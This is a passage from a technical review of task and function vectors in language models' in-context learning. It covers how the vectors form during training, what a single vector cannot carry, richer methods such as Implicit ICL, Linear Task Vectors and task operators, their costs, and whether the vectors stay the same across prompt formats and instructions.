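The ratio fell and then rose through the layers of Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder. It also did so in Mamba, a language model without attention, so the pattern doesn't require attention. Jiang and colleagues call the fall compression and the rise expansion, in which the model applies the task to the query and forms an answer. Some expansion is expected when the queries differ, because the final states have to encode different answers. The fall is more informative because the ratio was lowest at the layer where residual-stream task vectors worked best. People could therefore use the ratio to choose the layer for extraction without testing accuracy at every layer.

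#### More examples

To study how the vector changes with the number of examples $K$, Jiang and colleagues split it into three parts:

$$h_i(K) = \mu(\infty) + \big[\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)\big] + \big[h_i(K) - \mu(K)\big]$$

Here $h_i(K)$ is the vector from one prompt and $\mu(K)$ is the mean over many prompts with $K$ examples. The ideal vector $\mu(\infty)$ is the mean that unlimited examples would give. The first bracket is the bias, which all prompts with $K$ examples share, and the second bracket is the variation between prompts. In DeepSeek-Coder, both the length of the bias and the variance between prompts shrank roughly in proportion to $1/K$.

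Averaging would produce both trends. If the last token averages $K$ independent vectors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the result has variance $\sigma^2/K$. If the query also contributes about as much as one example, its share of the average is $1/(K+1)$, or a sixth with five examples and a sixteenth with fifteen. Jiang and colleagues prove both rates for one layer of simplified attention. In a real model, information passes between examples in the lower layers, so the vectors aren't independent and the match with $1/K$ can only be approximate.

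The mean vector also restored tasks better than vectors from single prompts did. The fitted sums in the 20-example test may likewise vary less between prompts than the real function vectors, which may help explain why they sometimes worked better.

The same picture helps explain why a few wrong examples do little damage. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the pairs were wrong, and up to that point the variation within each task stayed smaller than the distance between tasks. Errors late in the prompt did more harm than early ones. An error disturbed the states most at the next example, and its effect faded as correct examples followed.

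### When the vectors appear in training

Jiang and colleagues measured the ratio in saved checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 6.7 billion weights. They found that it was the same in every layer at the start of training, when the weights were random, and that the dip in the middle layers appeared and deepened as training went on.

A single pre-training run can't show which conditions are necessary, so Yang, Lin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch for *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). In their main test, a three-layer model receives pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear function $y = w \cdot x$ and has to predict the output for a new input. The hidden numbers $w$ define the task and change from prompt to prompt.

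Task vectors emerged without special measures to produce them. With a vector in place of the examples, the model's mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The error was lower still with the examples in the prompt, so the vector held only part of the information the model had extracted from them.

Yang and colleagues found task vectors only when each output directly followed its input and the prompt began with a special token where the vector could be inserted. When they put an extra token between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that a pre-trained language model uses the arrow to summarise the task because it has learned what arrows mean, while the extra token in their own models was only a placeholder.

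The vectors were clearest in models of moderate depth, and deeper models seemed to spread the information over several layers. Within a prompt, the vector was most distinct around the number of examples at which the few-shot error stopped falling, and it became less distinct after that. Jiang and colleagues found steady improvement with more examples, but they used simple letter and list tasks that a language model may already know. Here the model has to estimate new numbers each time.

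To get stronger vectors, Yang and colleagues add a second term to the training loss, which trains the model to predict well from the vector and the query alone. This also sets the vector's location in advance, so nobody has to search the layers for it. Models trained this way did about as well with the vector as with many examples, and their ordinary in-context learning was as good as before.

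## What can a single activation vector not carry, and what do richer interventions add?

A single activation vector often fails when the right operation depends on the query, when the answer has several parts, or when the model has to work out a new rule by comparing examples. Intervening at more layers and positions, or letting the change to the activations depend on the query, recovers much of the lost accuracy. The best of these methods still usually score below a few-shot prompt, but they let the model answer each query almost as fast as it would with no examples in the prompt.

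### One vector as one example

The additive account in the previous section describes how examples combine into a vector. Dong and colleagues' linear combination conjecture concerns how the model uses that vector. They propose that an injected vector acts as a single worked example, which is a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt.

Their theory concerns small transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the softmax. Each prompt contains inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i = Wx_i$, and the model has to predict the output for a new input without being given the matrix $W$. They show that training can settle on weights that make the hidden state at an arrow hold, up to scale, the same weighted sum of the inputs and of the outputs:

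$$x_v = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_v = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Because the task is linear, $y_v = Wx_v$, so this pair is itself a correct example of the task. The best single layer of attention estimates $W$ by adding up the products $y_i x_i^\top$ over the examples in the prompt. If the vector is the only example, the estimate is

$$\hat{W} \propto y_v x_v^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that it sends every input to a multiple of $y_v$. Suppose that "a" is $(1, 0)$, "A" is $(0, 1)$, and the vector acts like the example "a → A". The estimate is then the first of these matrices, while switching letters in both directions takes the second:

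$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix turns "a" into "A" but turns "A" into zero.

In general, no rank-one matrix can swap two nonzero vectors $x$ and $y$ unless $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Any rank-one matrix has the form $W = ab^\top$, so $Wx = (b \cdot x)\,a$ and $Wy = (b \cdot y)\,a$. If $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, both $x$ and $y$ are multiples of $a$, and therefore $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

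$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

so $c$ is 1 or −1. Both cases are possible, since $W = \pm xx^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ does what they require.

### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with tasks that mix a mapping and its inverse. A prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". Each query has only one correct answer, but the model has to notice which way to go. The table compares a ten-example prompt with a residual-stream task vector:

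| Task | Forwards: prompt / vector (%) | Backwards: prompt / vector (%) | Both ways: prompt / vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English to Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present to past tense | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
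| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

Letter case gives the clearest result, because the prompt still works perfectly. With the vector, the model finds the right letter but gets its case right only about half the time. On the other tasks, the prompt also does worse. Its accuracy on English and French falls from over 80% to 54%, so some of the vector's failure there comes from the model's own trouble with mixed prompts. But the vector loses more accuracy than the prompt does. Across these six tasks and two similar ones, the vector kept 92% of the prompt's accuracy in a single direction and 61% in both.

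Copying a letter and giving an antonym were exceptions, at 98% and 73% with the vector. Dong and colleagues match them to the two cases the proof allows, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. However, the proof covers only one pair at a time. A rank-one matrix can't copy several letters whose representations point in different directions, and it can't translate a list of different words even one way. The vector does both in Llama-7B, so the model's later layers must do much more than apply a rank-one matrix to the query.

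Another possible explanation for the same failures doesn't depend on linear attention. In a two-way prompt that ends in "D →", the last arrow's state may already encode the instruction "make it lower case". Moving that state to a new query would then give the wrong case half the time. Copying and antonyms would still work, because their instruction is the same for every query.

Dong and colleagues also tested the conjecture more directly. In their trained linear transformers, a vector did about as well as a prompt with one example. In Llama-13B, the vector did better than one ordinary example in four of five groups of tasks, with the largest gap on grammar (85.2% to 56.2%). This is consistent with the conjecture, since a mixture of ten examples may be more informative than any one of them.

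### Answers with several parts

Most tests of activation task vectors use tasks with one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a much broader collection of 3,096 tasks from a public set of instructions, with 30 input–output pairs for each task. They extracted residual-stream task vectors from Llama 3 8B using seven examples per prompt. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model graded the responses from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

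The vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32, but even there the average correctness mark was below 3. Some tasks transferred well, such as turning "It's crucial to save water" into the imperative "Save water". Others failed with the vector even though the few-shot prompt worked. For example, when asked to label the parts of speech in a sentence, the model repeated the sentence. Format marks were higher than correctness marks, so the vectors seem to convey the kind of answer better than the operation that produces it.

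Tikhonov and colleagues then examined one composite task closely. The model read a description of a car and had to write a short JSON record, a structured text format, with its colour, city and model. They compared three ways of generating the record from a prompt without examples. One used no vector and another used the usual vector at the arrow. The third replaced the hidden state at each step with the state from the matching position in an example's record. These are the average probabilities of the correct next token over 100 descriptions:

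| Next token | No vector | Vector at the arrow | Vector for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow changed almost nothing. The vectors for single steps also did more than copy the example. In one case, the example's car was green and the new one was red, and the state from the colon before "green" made the model write "red". That state appears to encode an instruction like "give the colour now". The model seems to form each instruction shortly before using it, so the arrow is too early a point to extract a vector. The evidence is from one model and one invented task, though, and the step-by-step method intervenes many times, while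 the usual method intervenes once.

### Rules that take several examples to infer

A single example such as "France → Paris" can identify a task the model already knows, but it can't define an arbitrary new rule. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used rules such as "0 for strings of up to five characters, 1 for longer ones", where the model has to compare several examples to find the boundary.

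They call the state at the end of the prompt the global task vector and the states at the examples' answer tokens local task vectors. To test the local vectors, they patched them all into the same positions of another prompt, with different examples and random labels. The table gives results for LLaMA-7B at the best layer. The averaged global vector is a mean over many prompts:

| Task | Few-shot prompt (%) | Global vector, one prompt (%) | Global vector, averaged (%) | Local vectors (%) |
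|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a simple string | 79 | 49 | 63 | 66 |
| Length of a random string | 80 | 55 | 56 | 65 |
| Digit of at least 5 | 69 | 63 | 57 | 65 |
| Larger of two numbers, 16 examples | 67 | 53 | 49 | 55 |
| Country to capital | 86 | 83 | 92 | 80 |
| Person to religion | 87 | 49 | 71 | 80 |

The local vectors did better than the global one on the four invented rules, but they recovered only part of the prompt's advantage over the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The pattern varies between models. In Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the averaged global vector scored 80% on comparing two numbers, while the local vectors and the prompt scored under 60%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works consistently across all tasks and models.

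Erasing information gives clearer evidence that the two kinds of task differ. When Zheng and colleagues erased the hidden states at the answer tokens of a capitals prompt, accuracy dropped only after they had erased all of them. On the string-length task, accuracy fell gradually as they erased more. This makes sense if any one country and its capital are enough to identify the familiar task, while each labelled string gives more information about the unfamiliar rule.

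Zheng and colleagues found that removing the components that encode each string's length ruined performance in early layers but did little harm from about layer 13 onward. By then, the answer tokens seem to hold a more abstract result of the comparison, so the local vectors do not simply store the examples. Local vectors worked best when patched into layers 6 to 10, and global vectors in layers 12 to 15, which fits the order in which the model gathers information from the examples.

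Zheng and colleagues suggest that averaging works for factual tasks because their local vectors converge, and fails for new rules because the vectors differ. One of their tests doesn't fit this explanation neatly. When they replaced every local vector in a prompt with the average of them all, accuracy fell to 0% on the five factual tasks but was still 66% on simple strings. Averaging may have mixed up the particular answers that these positions also encode.

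#### Is one vector simply too small?

A task can need far fewer dimensions than the 4,096 in a Llama 3 8B hidden state. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave the model prompts about several kinds of factual relation and corrupted the examples so that they no longer showed a consistent relation. Restoring only the part of the hidden state in a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Restoring all the other dimensions recovered none of it.

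For these relations, less than 2% of the dimensions hold most of the recoverable information about the task. Tang and colleagues don't claim that the whole mechanism is this small, and their tasks share a simple structure. But the result makes it less likely that vectors fail because they have too few dimensions. It matters more where the information is, when the model forms it, and whether the same change works for every query.

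### Several vectors at once

If a vector acts as one example, several vectors should act as several examples. Dong and colleagues therefore replaced the hidden state at every arrow of a few-shot prompt with a vector from a separate ten-example prompt. In Llama-13B, a four-example prompt averaged 81.5% without added vectors, 84.7% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 85.6% with vectors at all five arrows. On tasks that run both ways, the averages were 67.2%, 70.4% and 72.5%, respectively.

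Most of the gain comes from the first vector. The comparison also favours the vectors, because they draw on five prompts of ten examples each, while the plain prompt has four examples. Because the method keeps those four examples in the prompt, it adds preparation without reducing the compute per query.

Adding ordinary examples to a vector improved accuracy more than adding extra vectors did. On two-way tasks, accuracy rose from 50.7% with a vector alone to 70.4% with a vector and four examples. Accuracy on factual tasks rose about as much, from 68.8% to 88.7%, so the gain doesn't show that the vector specifically lacked information about direction.

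### A context vector in every layer

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, extract information at every layer. Their method, Implicit ICL, runs the model on each example separately and records the attention output and the MLP output at the last token. It averages these over the examples to get two vectors per layer, $\bar{a}_\ell$ and $\bar{m}_\ell$. For a new query, it mixes them with the model's own outputs at every token:

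$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \big(\lambda^a_\ell\, \bar{a}_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\, a_\ell\big) + \big(\lambda^m_\ell\, \bar{m}_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\, m_\ell\big)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. The model is unedited when every $\lambda$ is 0 and every $\beta$ is 1. Gradient descent fits each layer's four coefficients to the same examples and their labels. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so there are only 128 coefficients, and training them takes one or two minutes on one GPU.

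On nine text classification tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 58.1% with no examples, 66.2% with a residual-stream task vector, 75.1% with Implicit ICL and 76.4% with a few-shot prompt. Implicit ICL nearly matches the prompt partly because of one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, on which the prompt scored 52.6% and Implicit ICL 73.8%. Without that task, the prompt averages 79.3% and Implicit ICL 75.3%.

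In Li and colleagues' ablations, using only the last token reduced the average to 66.8%, and using only the middle third of the layers reduced it to 64.1%. Using MLP outputs alone gave 70.3%, compared with 67.0% for attention outputs alone. Function vectors leave out the MLPs, so they may miss something useful. The average was 63.6% when the method could only add the context vectors in positive amounts, without rescaling the model's own outputs.

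Much of the task information in Implicit ICL may be in the coefficients rather than the averaged vectors. Pairing the examples with random labels hardly affected the context vectors, but training the coefficients on random labels undermined the method. Kwon and colleagues later tested Implicit ICL with default coefficients instead of training them for each task. Llama 2 13B then averaged 60.4% on eight tasks, barely above the unedited model's 59.2%. The context vectors probably convey the topic and format, while the trained coefficients determine how the model uses them to choose between labels.

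### Learned and learnable vectors

Three recent methods share the abbreviation LTV. *Learned* and *Learnable* Task Vectors both involve gradient descent, while the *Linear* Task Vector uses an ordinary regression.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trains the vector directly instead of recording it from a run of the model. These Learned Task Vectors were more accurate than extracted ones. They also worked at any layer or position, and in prompts that already contained examples. Extracted vectors are much more sensitive to the choice of layer, so a poor result with one doesn't rule out a different vector working at the same layer.

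Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, stay closer to function vectors. Their Learnable Task Vector for layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ is a head's average output on prompts for the task. Training adjusts only the weights $\omega_{\ell j}$, one for each of GPT-J's 448 heads, so that the model gives the right answer on prompts with shuffled labels. A function vector would give a weight of 1 to the chosen heads and 0 to the rest. Learning the weights avoids having to choose heads and an injection layer by hand.

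A Learned Task Vector is trained to produce the right answers, but the model may never create that vector in an ordinary run. Its success therefore shows that the frozen model can perform the task, but is weaker evidence of how the model stores the task when it reads examples. Learned vectors can still help explain how a vector takes effect. Yang and colleagues found that they act mainly through what attention heads copy and write, with a few heads mattering most. Later layers rotate a vector inserted early towards directions that favour the relevant labels, but mostly rescale one inserted late.

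### A linear map from the query

Kwon and colleagues compute a different vector for each query. Let $h_0(x)$ be the final hidden state for query $x$ without examples and $h_1(x)$ the state with examples. Their Linear Task Vector predicts the difference between them from $h_0(x)$:

$$v(x) = M h_0(x)$$

To find the matrix $M$, they run 256 unlabelled queries with and without the same 30 labelled examples, then solve a ridge regression:

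$$\min_M \sum_{j} \big\lVert h_1(x_j) - h_0(x_j) - M h_0(x_j) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the entries of $M$ small. A single formula gives the solution, without gradient descent. $M$ can have rank up to 256, so the added vector can point in many directions depending on the query.

These are average accuracies over eight classification tasks, including sentiment, news topics and types of question:

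| Model | No examples (%) | Function vector (%) | Residual-stream task vector (%) | Linear Task Vector (%) | Few-shot prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 66.8 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |

The Linear Task Vector clearly outperforms the fixed vectors but remains 3.5 and 7.2 points below the prompt. Kwon and colleagues instead trained low-rank adapters to imitate the few-shot hidden states. The adapters were less accurate with 10 examples but more accurate with 30 or 50, and they took about three times as long to prepare.

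This method works at the very end of the model, where function vectors have almost no effect, because $M$ uses the query's own hidden state. By the final layer, that state usually encodes that a film review is positive, even if the model isn't about to output the word "positive". A linear map can translate this information into the right label. The method's success suggests that, in classification, examples mainly affect how the model expresses information it already represents. The method would probably help less on a task where examples change the computation in the middle layers, because a map at the end cannot reproduce that change.

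Kwon and colleagues also extended the method so that a model with 72 billion weights could supply the vectors for one with 7 billion. This raised the smaller model's average from 73.6% with its own vectors to 80.0%, close to the 80.6% it reached with a prompt. But its accuracy on the question-type task fell by 13 points, because the larger model was worse than the smaller one at that task when given examples.

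### Scaling as well as adding

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from what examples do to a single attention head. The head divides its attention between the examples and the rest of the prompt. Let $w$ be the share that goes to the rest, $u'$ the output the head would have if it ignored the examples, and $b$ the sum of what it copies from the examples, weighted by attention. Then the head's actual output is

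$$u = w u' + b$$

This follows directly from how attention works. The examples draw attention away from the query, which shrinks $u'$, and they add $b$.

Adding a fixed vector can reproduce the shift by $b$ in $u = wu' + b$, but not the scaling by $w$. Suppose $w = 0.6$ and $b = (0, 1)$. A query with $u' = (2, 0)$ gives $u = (1.2, 1)$, a change of $(-0.8, 1)$, while a query with $u' = (0, 2)$ gives $u = (0, 2.2)$, a change of $(0, 0.2)$. No single vector can produce both changes, because adding it changes every query by the same amount.

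A task operator stores $w$ and $b$ for every head in every layer. Xiong and colleagues average them over 32 unlabelled queries. They keep one set of values for each fixed token in the prompt template, one for all the words of the query, and one for all the tokens of the answer. For a new query without examples, the model uses these values to rescale and shift each head's output. The equation is exact for one query in one run, but the averaged values are approximate because attention varies from query to query.

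They tested the method on four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with eight examples:

| Task | No examples (%) | Residual-stream task vector (%) | Function vector (%) | Task operator (%) | Few-shot prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Upper case | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
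| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.2 | 22.7 | 19.7 | 33.3 | 34.9 |

The operator's largest advantage over both vectors is on reversing a sequence, where every output token depends on a different part of the input. It also gained a lot on maths, but it may not be transferring reasoning. Eight examples are unlikely to teach a model enough maths to raise its score from 19% to 61%, so they may mainly show it how to lay out a solution and state the final answer. In the Llama models, neither the examples nor the operator helped much with competition maths.

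#### Does the scaling make the difference?

Xiong and colleagues tested the two parts separately in Qwen3-4B, changing only the template tokens. Translation accuracy was 67.2% with both parts and 0% with either part alone, so they conclude that scaling is essential.

However, adding alone can still carry a task. On converting words to upper case, adding without scaling also scored 0% in this test, but an ordinary function vector, which is a single addition with no scaling, scored 94.5% in the same model. On school maths, adding without scaling reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 34.9%. Adding a vector in every layer without shrinking anything probably disrupts the model, so interventions this extensive seem to need scaling.

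The choice of positions mattered at least as much on harder tasks. With changes at the template tokens only, Qwen3-4B reversed 7.8% of sequences correctly. Changing the query and answer tokens as well raised this to 39.1%, close to the 43.8% it reached with the prompt. The extra positions did not improve translation or conversion to upper case. This fits the results on JSON records. When the answer takes a single step, the model can hold the task at the end of the prompt, but longer operations need information at the tokens where each step takes place.

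More examples don't always improve the operator. As their number grows, the heads give almost all their attention to the examples, $w$ approaches zero, and small errors matter more. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by computing operators from batches of eight examples and averaging them. With 64 examples, the averaged operator even outperformed the few-shot prompt when Llama 3.1 8B was tested on removing duplicates.

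### Costs compared with a prompt

Li and colleagues calculate that storing the keys and values for a prompt's examples takes $2MDL$ numbers, for $M$ example tokens, a hidden state of width $D$ and $L$ layers. The table applies this to a model like Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, at two bytes per number:

| What someone stores | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values for 1,000 example tokens | 262 million | 524 MB |
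| One vector, extracted or learned | 4,096 | 8 kB |
| Implicit ICL | 262,272 | 0.5 MB |
| Linear Task Vector | 16.8 million | 34 MB |
| Task operator, for each token or group of tokens | 132,096 | 0.26 MB |

Implicit ICL takes about as much space as the keys and values of a single token. A task operator for a ten-token template, plus one set of values for the query and one for the answer, would take about 3 MB. All of these are small compared with the prompt's stored keys and values, so the choice between them will usually depend on accuracy and preparation time.

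Kwon and colleagues timed several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. A query took 0.022 seconds with no examples, 0.224 seconds with the few-shot prompt, and 0.023 seconds with the Linear Task Vector. The Linear Task Vector took 43 seconds to prepare and saves 0.2 seconds per query, so it breaks even after about 210 queries. A residual-stream task vector takes 28 seconds to prepare and breaks even after about 140 queries. A function vector takes 199 seconds, because of the search for heads, and breaks even after more than 1,200 queries. Storing the examples' keys and values would make the few-shot prompt faster and raise all three break-even points. For a few dozen queries, the few-shot prompt takes less time overall and is usually more accurate.

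## Is the vector the same when the task is posed in another way?

Function vectors don't encode only the task, such as "give the opposite", but also vary with how the prompt poses it. Vectors for one concept differ almost completely between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and instructions mostly engage different attention heads from worked examples. Changing the language of the input matters much less, at least when the rest of the prompt stays in English.

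Researchers have tested two separate properties of task vectors, portability and invariance. Let $v_{t,f}$ be the vector for task $t$ extracted from prompts in format $f$. The vector is portable if adding it to a prompt in another format $g$ makes the model do the task. It is invariant if prompts in format $g$ give nearly the same vector, $v_{t,g} \approx v_{t,f}$. When Todd and colleagues added an antonym vector to ordinary sentences, they tested only portability.

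### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

*Causality ≠ Invariance* tests invariance on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights. The researchers chose seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, and wrote 50 prompts per concept in each of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt gives a word and four options, and the model answers with a letter.

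In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, even across seven concepts. The multiple-choice vector for antonyms is therefore much closer to the multiple-choice vector for plurals than to the open-ended vector for antonyms.

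The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts required the model to write out the word instead of a letter, so the grouping doesn't seem to come only from the difference in how the model answers. The vectors also stayed nearly perpendicular when they included only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats.

However, nearly perpendicular vectors can still have something in common. Suppose the first entry encodes the antonym task and the other two encode the format:

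$$v_{\text{open}} = (1, 3, 0), \qquad v_{\text{choice}} = (1, 0, 3), \qquad \cos(v_{\text{open}}, v_{\text{choice}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.1$$

The task part of the vector is identical across formats, but the larger format parts hide it. The argument that a shared concept would show up in the cosine holds only if the concept makes up a substantial part of each vector. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the vectors would be a more sensitive test.

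### Concept vectors

The researchers also looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way across formats. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each head $a$, they recorded its output on all 1,050 prompts and computed the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair. A second table, $C$, marks which pairs share a concept, whatever their formats. The head's score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two:

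$$\text{RSA}(a) = \rho(S, C), \qquad S_{ij} = \cos\big(a(p_i), a(p_j)\big), \qquad C_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i \text{ and } p_j \text{ share a concept} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, four prompts, one for antonyms and one for plurals in each of two formats, form six pairs, two of which share a concept. A head scores 0.83, the highest possible in this example, if its outputs are most similar for those two pairs. It scores 0 if its outputs are most similar for the two pairs that share a format and next most similar for the two that share a concept.

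A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest RSA scores. A function vector instead uses the heads with the largest causal effects. The table shows how many heads appear in both rankings:

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

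The two sets hardly overlap when each has 20 heads or fewer, but at 100 heads each they share 28. Two random sets of 100 would share about 10, since Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. The two kinds of head also lie in similar layers.

To compare their effects, the researchers injected both kinds of vector into prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two of English-to-French translation. Without a vector, the models tended to translate the query, and the vector was supposed to make them return to the first concept. These are the tokens whose probability rose most in Llama 3.1 70B when the first concept was antonyms and the query was "salty":

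| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts encoded the language as well as the concept. The vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model output an opening bracket, as it would before an answer letter.

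This is a single query, but the wider results are similar. Function vectors gave larger gains when the formats matched but often lost their effect when they didn't, while concept vectors gave smaller but steadier gains. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the models towards French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did. Function vectors may therefore encode something like "answer in a foreign language" rather than a particular language.

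A serious limitation of concept vectors is that they do almost nothing in a prompt with only a query. They would barely qualify as task vectors by the usual test for activation task vectors. They seem to strengthen a concept that the prompt already contains, but not to introduce one.

### How a vector can work in a format it doesn't match

The same paper also reports a test of portability. The researchers took each head's average output on prompts in one format and patched it into prompts in another format whose examples no longer showed a consistent relation. The table gives the largest gain from any single head in Llama 3.1 70B:

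| Source of the output | Prompt that received it | Gain in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Function vectors from multiple-choice and open-ended prompts are nearly perpendicular. Even so, the output of one attention head from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended answer by 23 percentage points. There was almost no transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts. The five heads with the largest effects always included at least one of the top five function vector heads and never any of the top five concept vector heads.

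A vector taken from one way of posing a task can therefore work in another, even though the two ways produce different vectors. The later layers may respond to several directions as signals for the same task, or they may respond to a small part that the vectors share, like the first entry in the example above. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

This also resolves the apparent conflict with Todd and colleagues' result. They didn't extract a second antonym vector from sentences and compare it with the one from lists of word pairs. Their sentences were also more like those lists than a multiple-choice question is, because the model had to continue both the sentences and the lists with a word.

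### Examples and written instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". They had a large language model write instructions for 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best for each task. They then chose the top 20 heads by causal effect as before, except that they replaced the instruction with unrelated text, whereas Todd and colleagues had shuffled the labels.

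In the best models, adding this vector to a prompt with only a query raised accuracy from under 20% to over 50%. The instructions themselves worked much better. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.1% with them and 7.7% with only the query.

Examples and instructions shared 7 of their top 20 attention heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and 4 of 20 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms partly overlap, though most of the heads differ. These four models also seem to use more heads for instructions, because the top 20 heads for examples had on average two to five times the causal effect of the top 20 for instructions.

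Adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone in three of the four models. This suggests that the two vectors carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, which combine the heads for one kind of prompt with those heads' outputs on the other kind. Using the heads for instructions with their outputs on example prompts generally lost less accuracy than the reverse. They take this as a sign that learning from examples is more basic to language models. They also note that the heads for instructions have larger effects on example prompts than the heads for examples have on instructed prompts.

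Davidson and colleagues add that effects aren't larger on example prompts in general, since the median head has a larger effect on instructed prompts. But the top heads do have larger effects on example prompts, and the comparison reverses if one divides each effect by that of the top heads for the same kind of prompt. On example prompts, the instruction heads have 16–25% of the effect of the example heads, while on instructed prompts, the example heads have 28–50% of the effect of the instruction heads. The causal scores therefore don't clearly support the asymmetry.

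A base model that forms poor instruction vectors can sometimes use those from an instruction-tuned model. These vectors substantially improved the performance of three of the base models that Davidson and colleagues tested, but not the Llama 3.2 ones. In the OLMo 2 family, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on human preferences, but the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference.

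These results are evidence against examples and instructions producing one common function vector. As Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, the model could still have a common representation elsewhere. The outputs of the shared heads became more alike in later layers, which would be consistent with two partly separate processes that converge. The experiments covered only simple tasks and models with at most 8 billion weights.

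### Emotion detection in five languages

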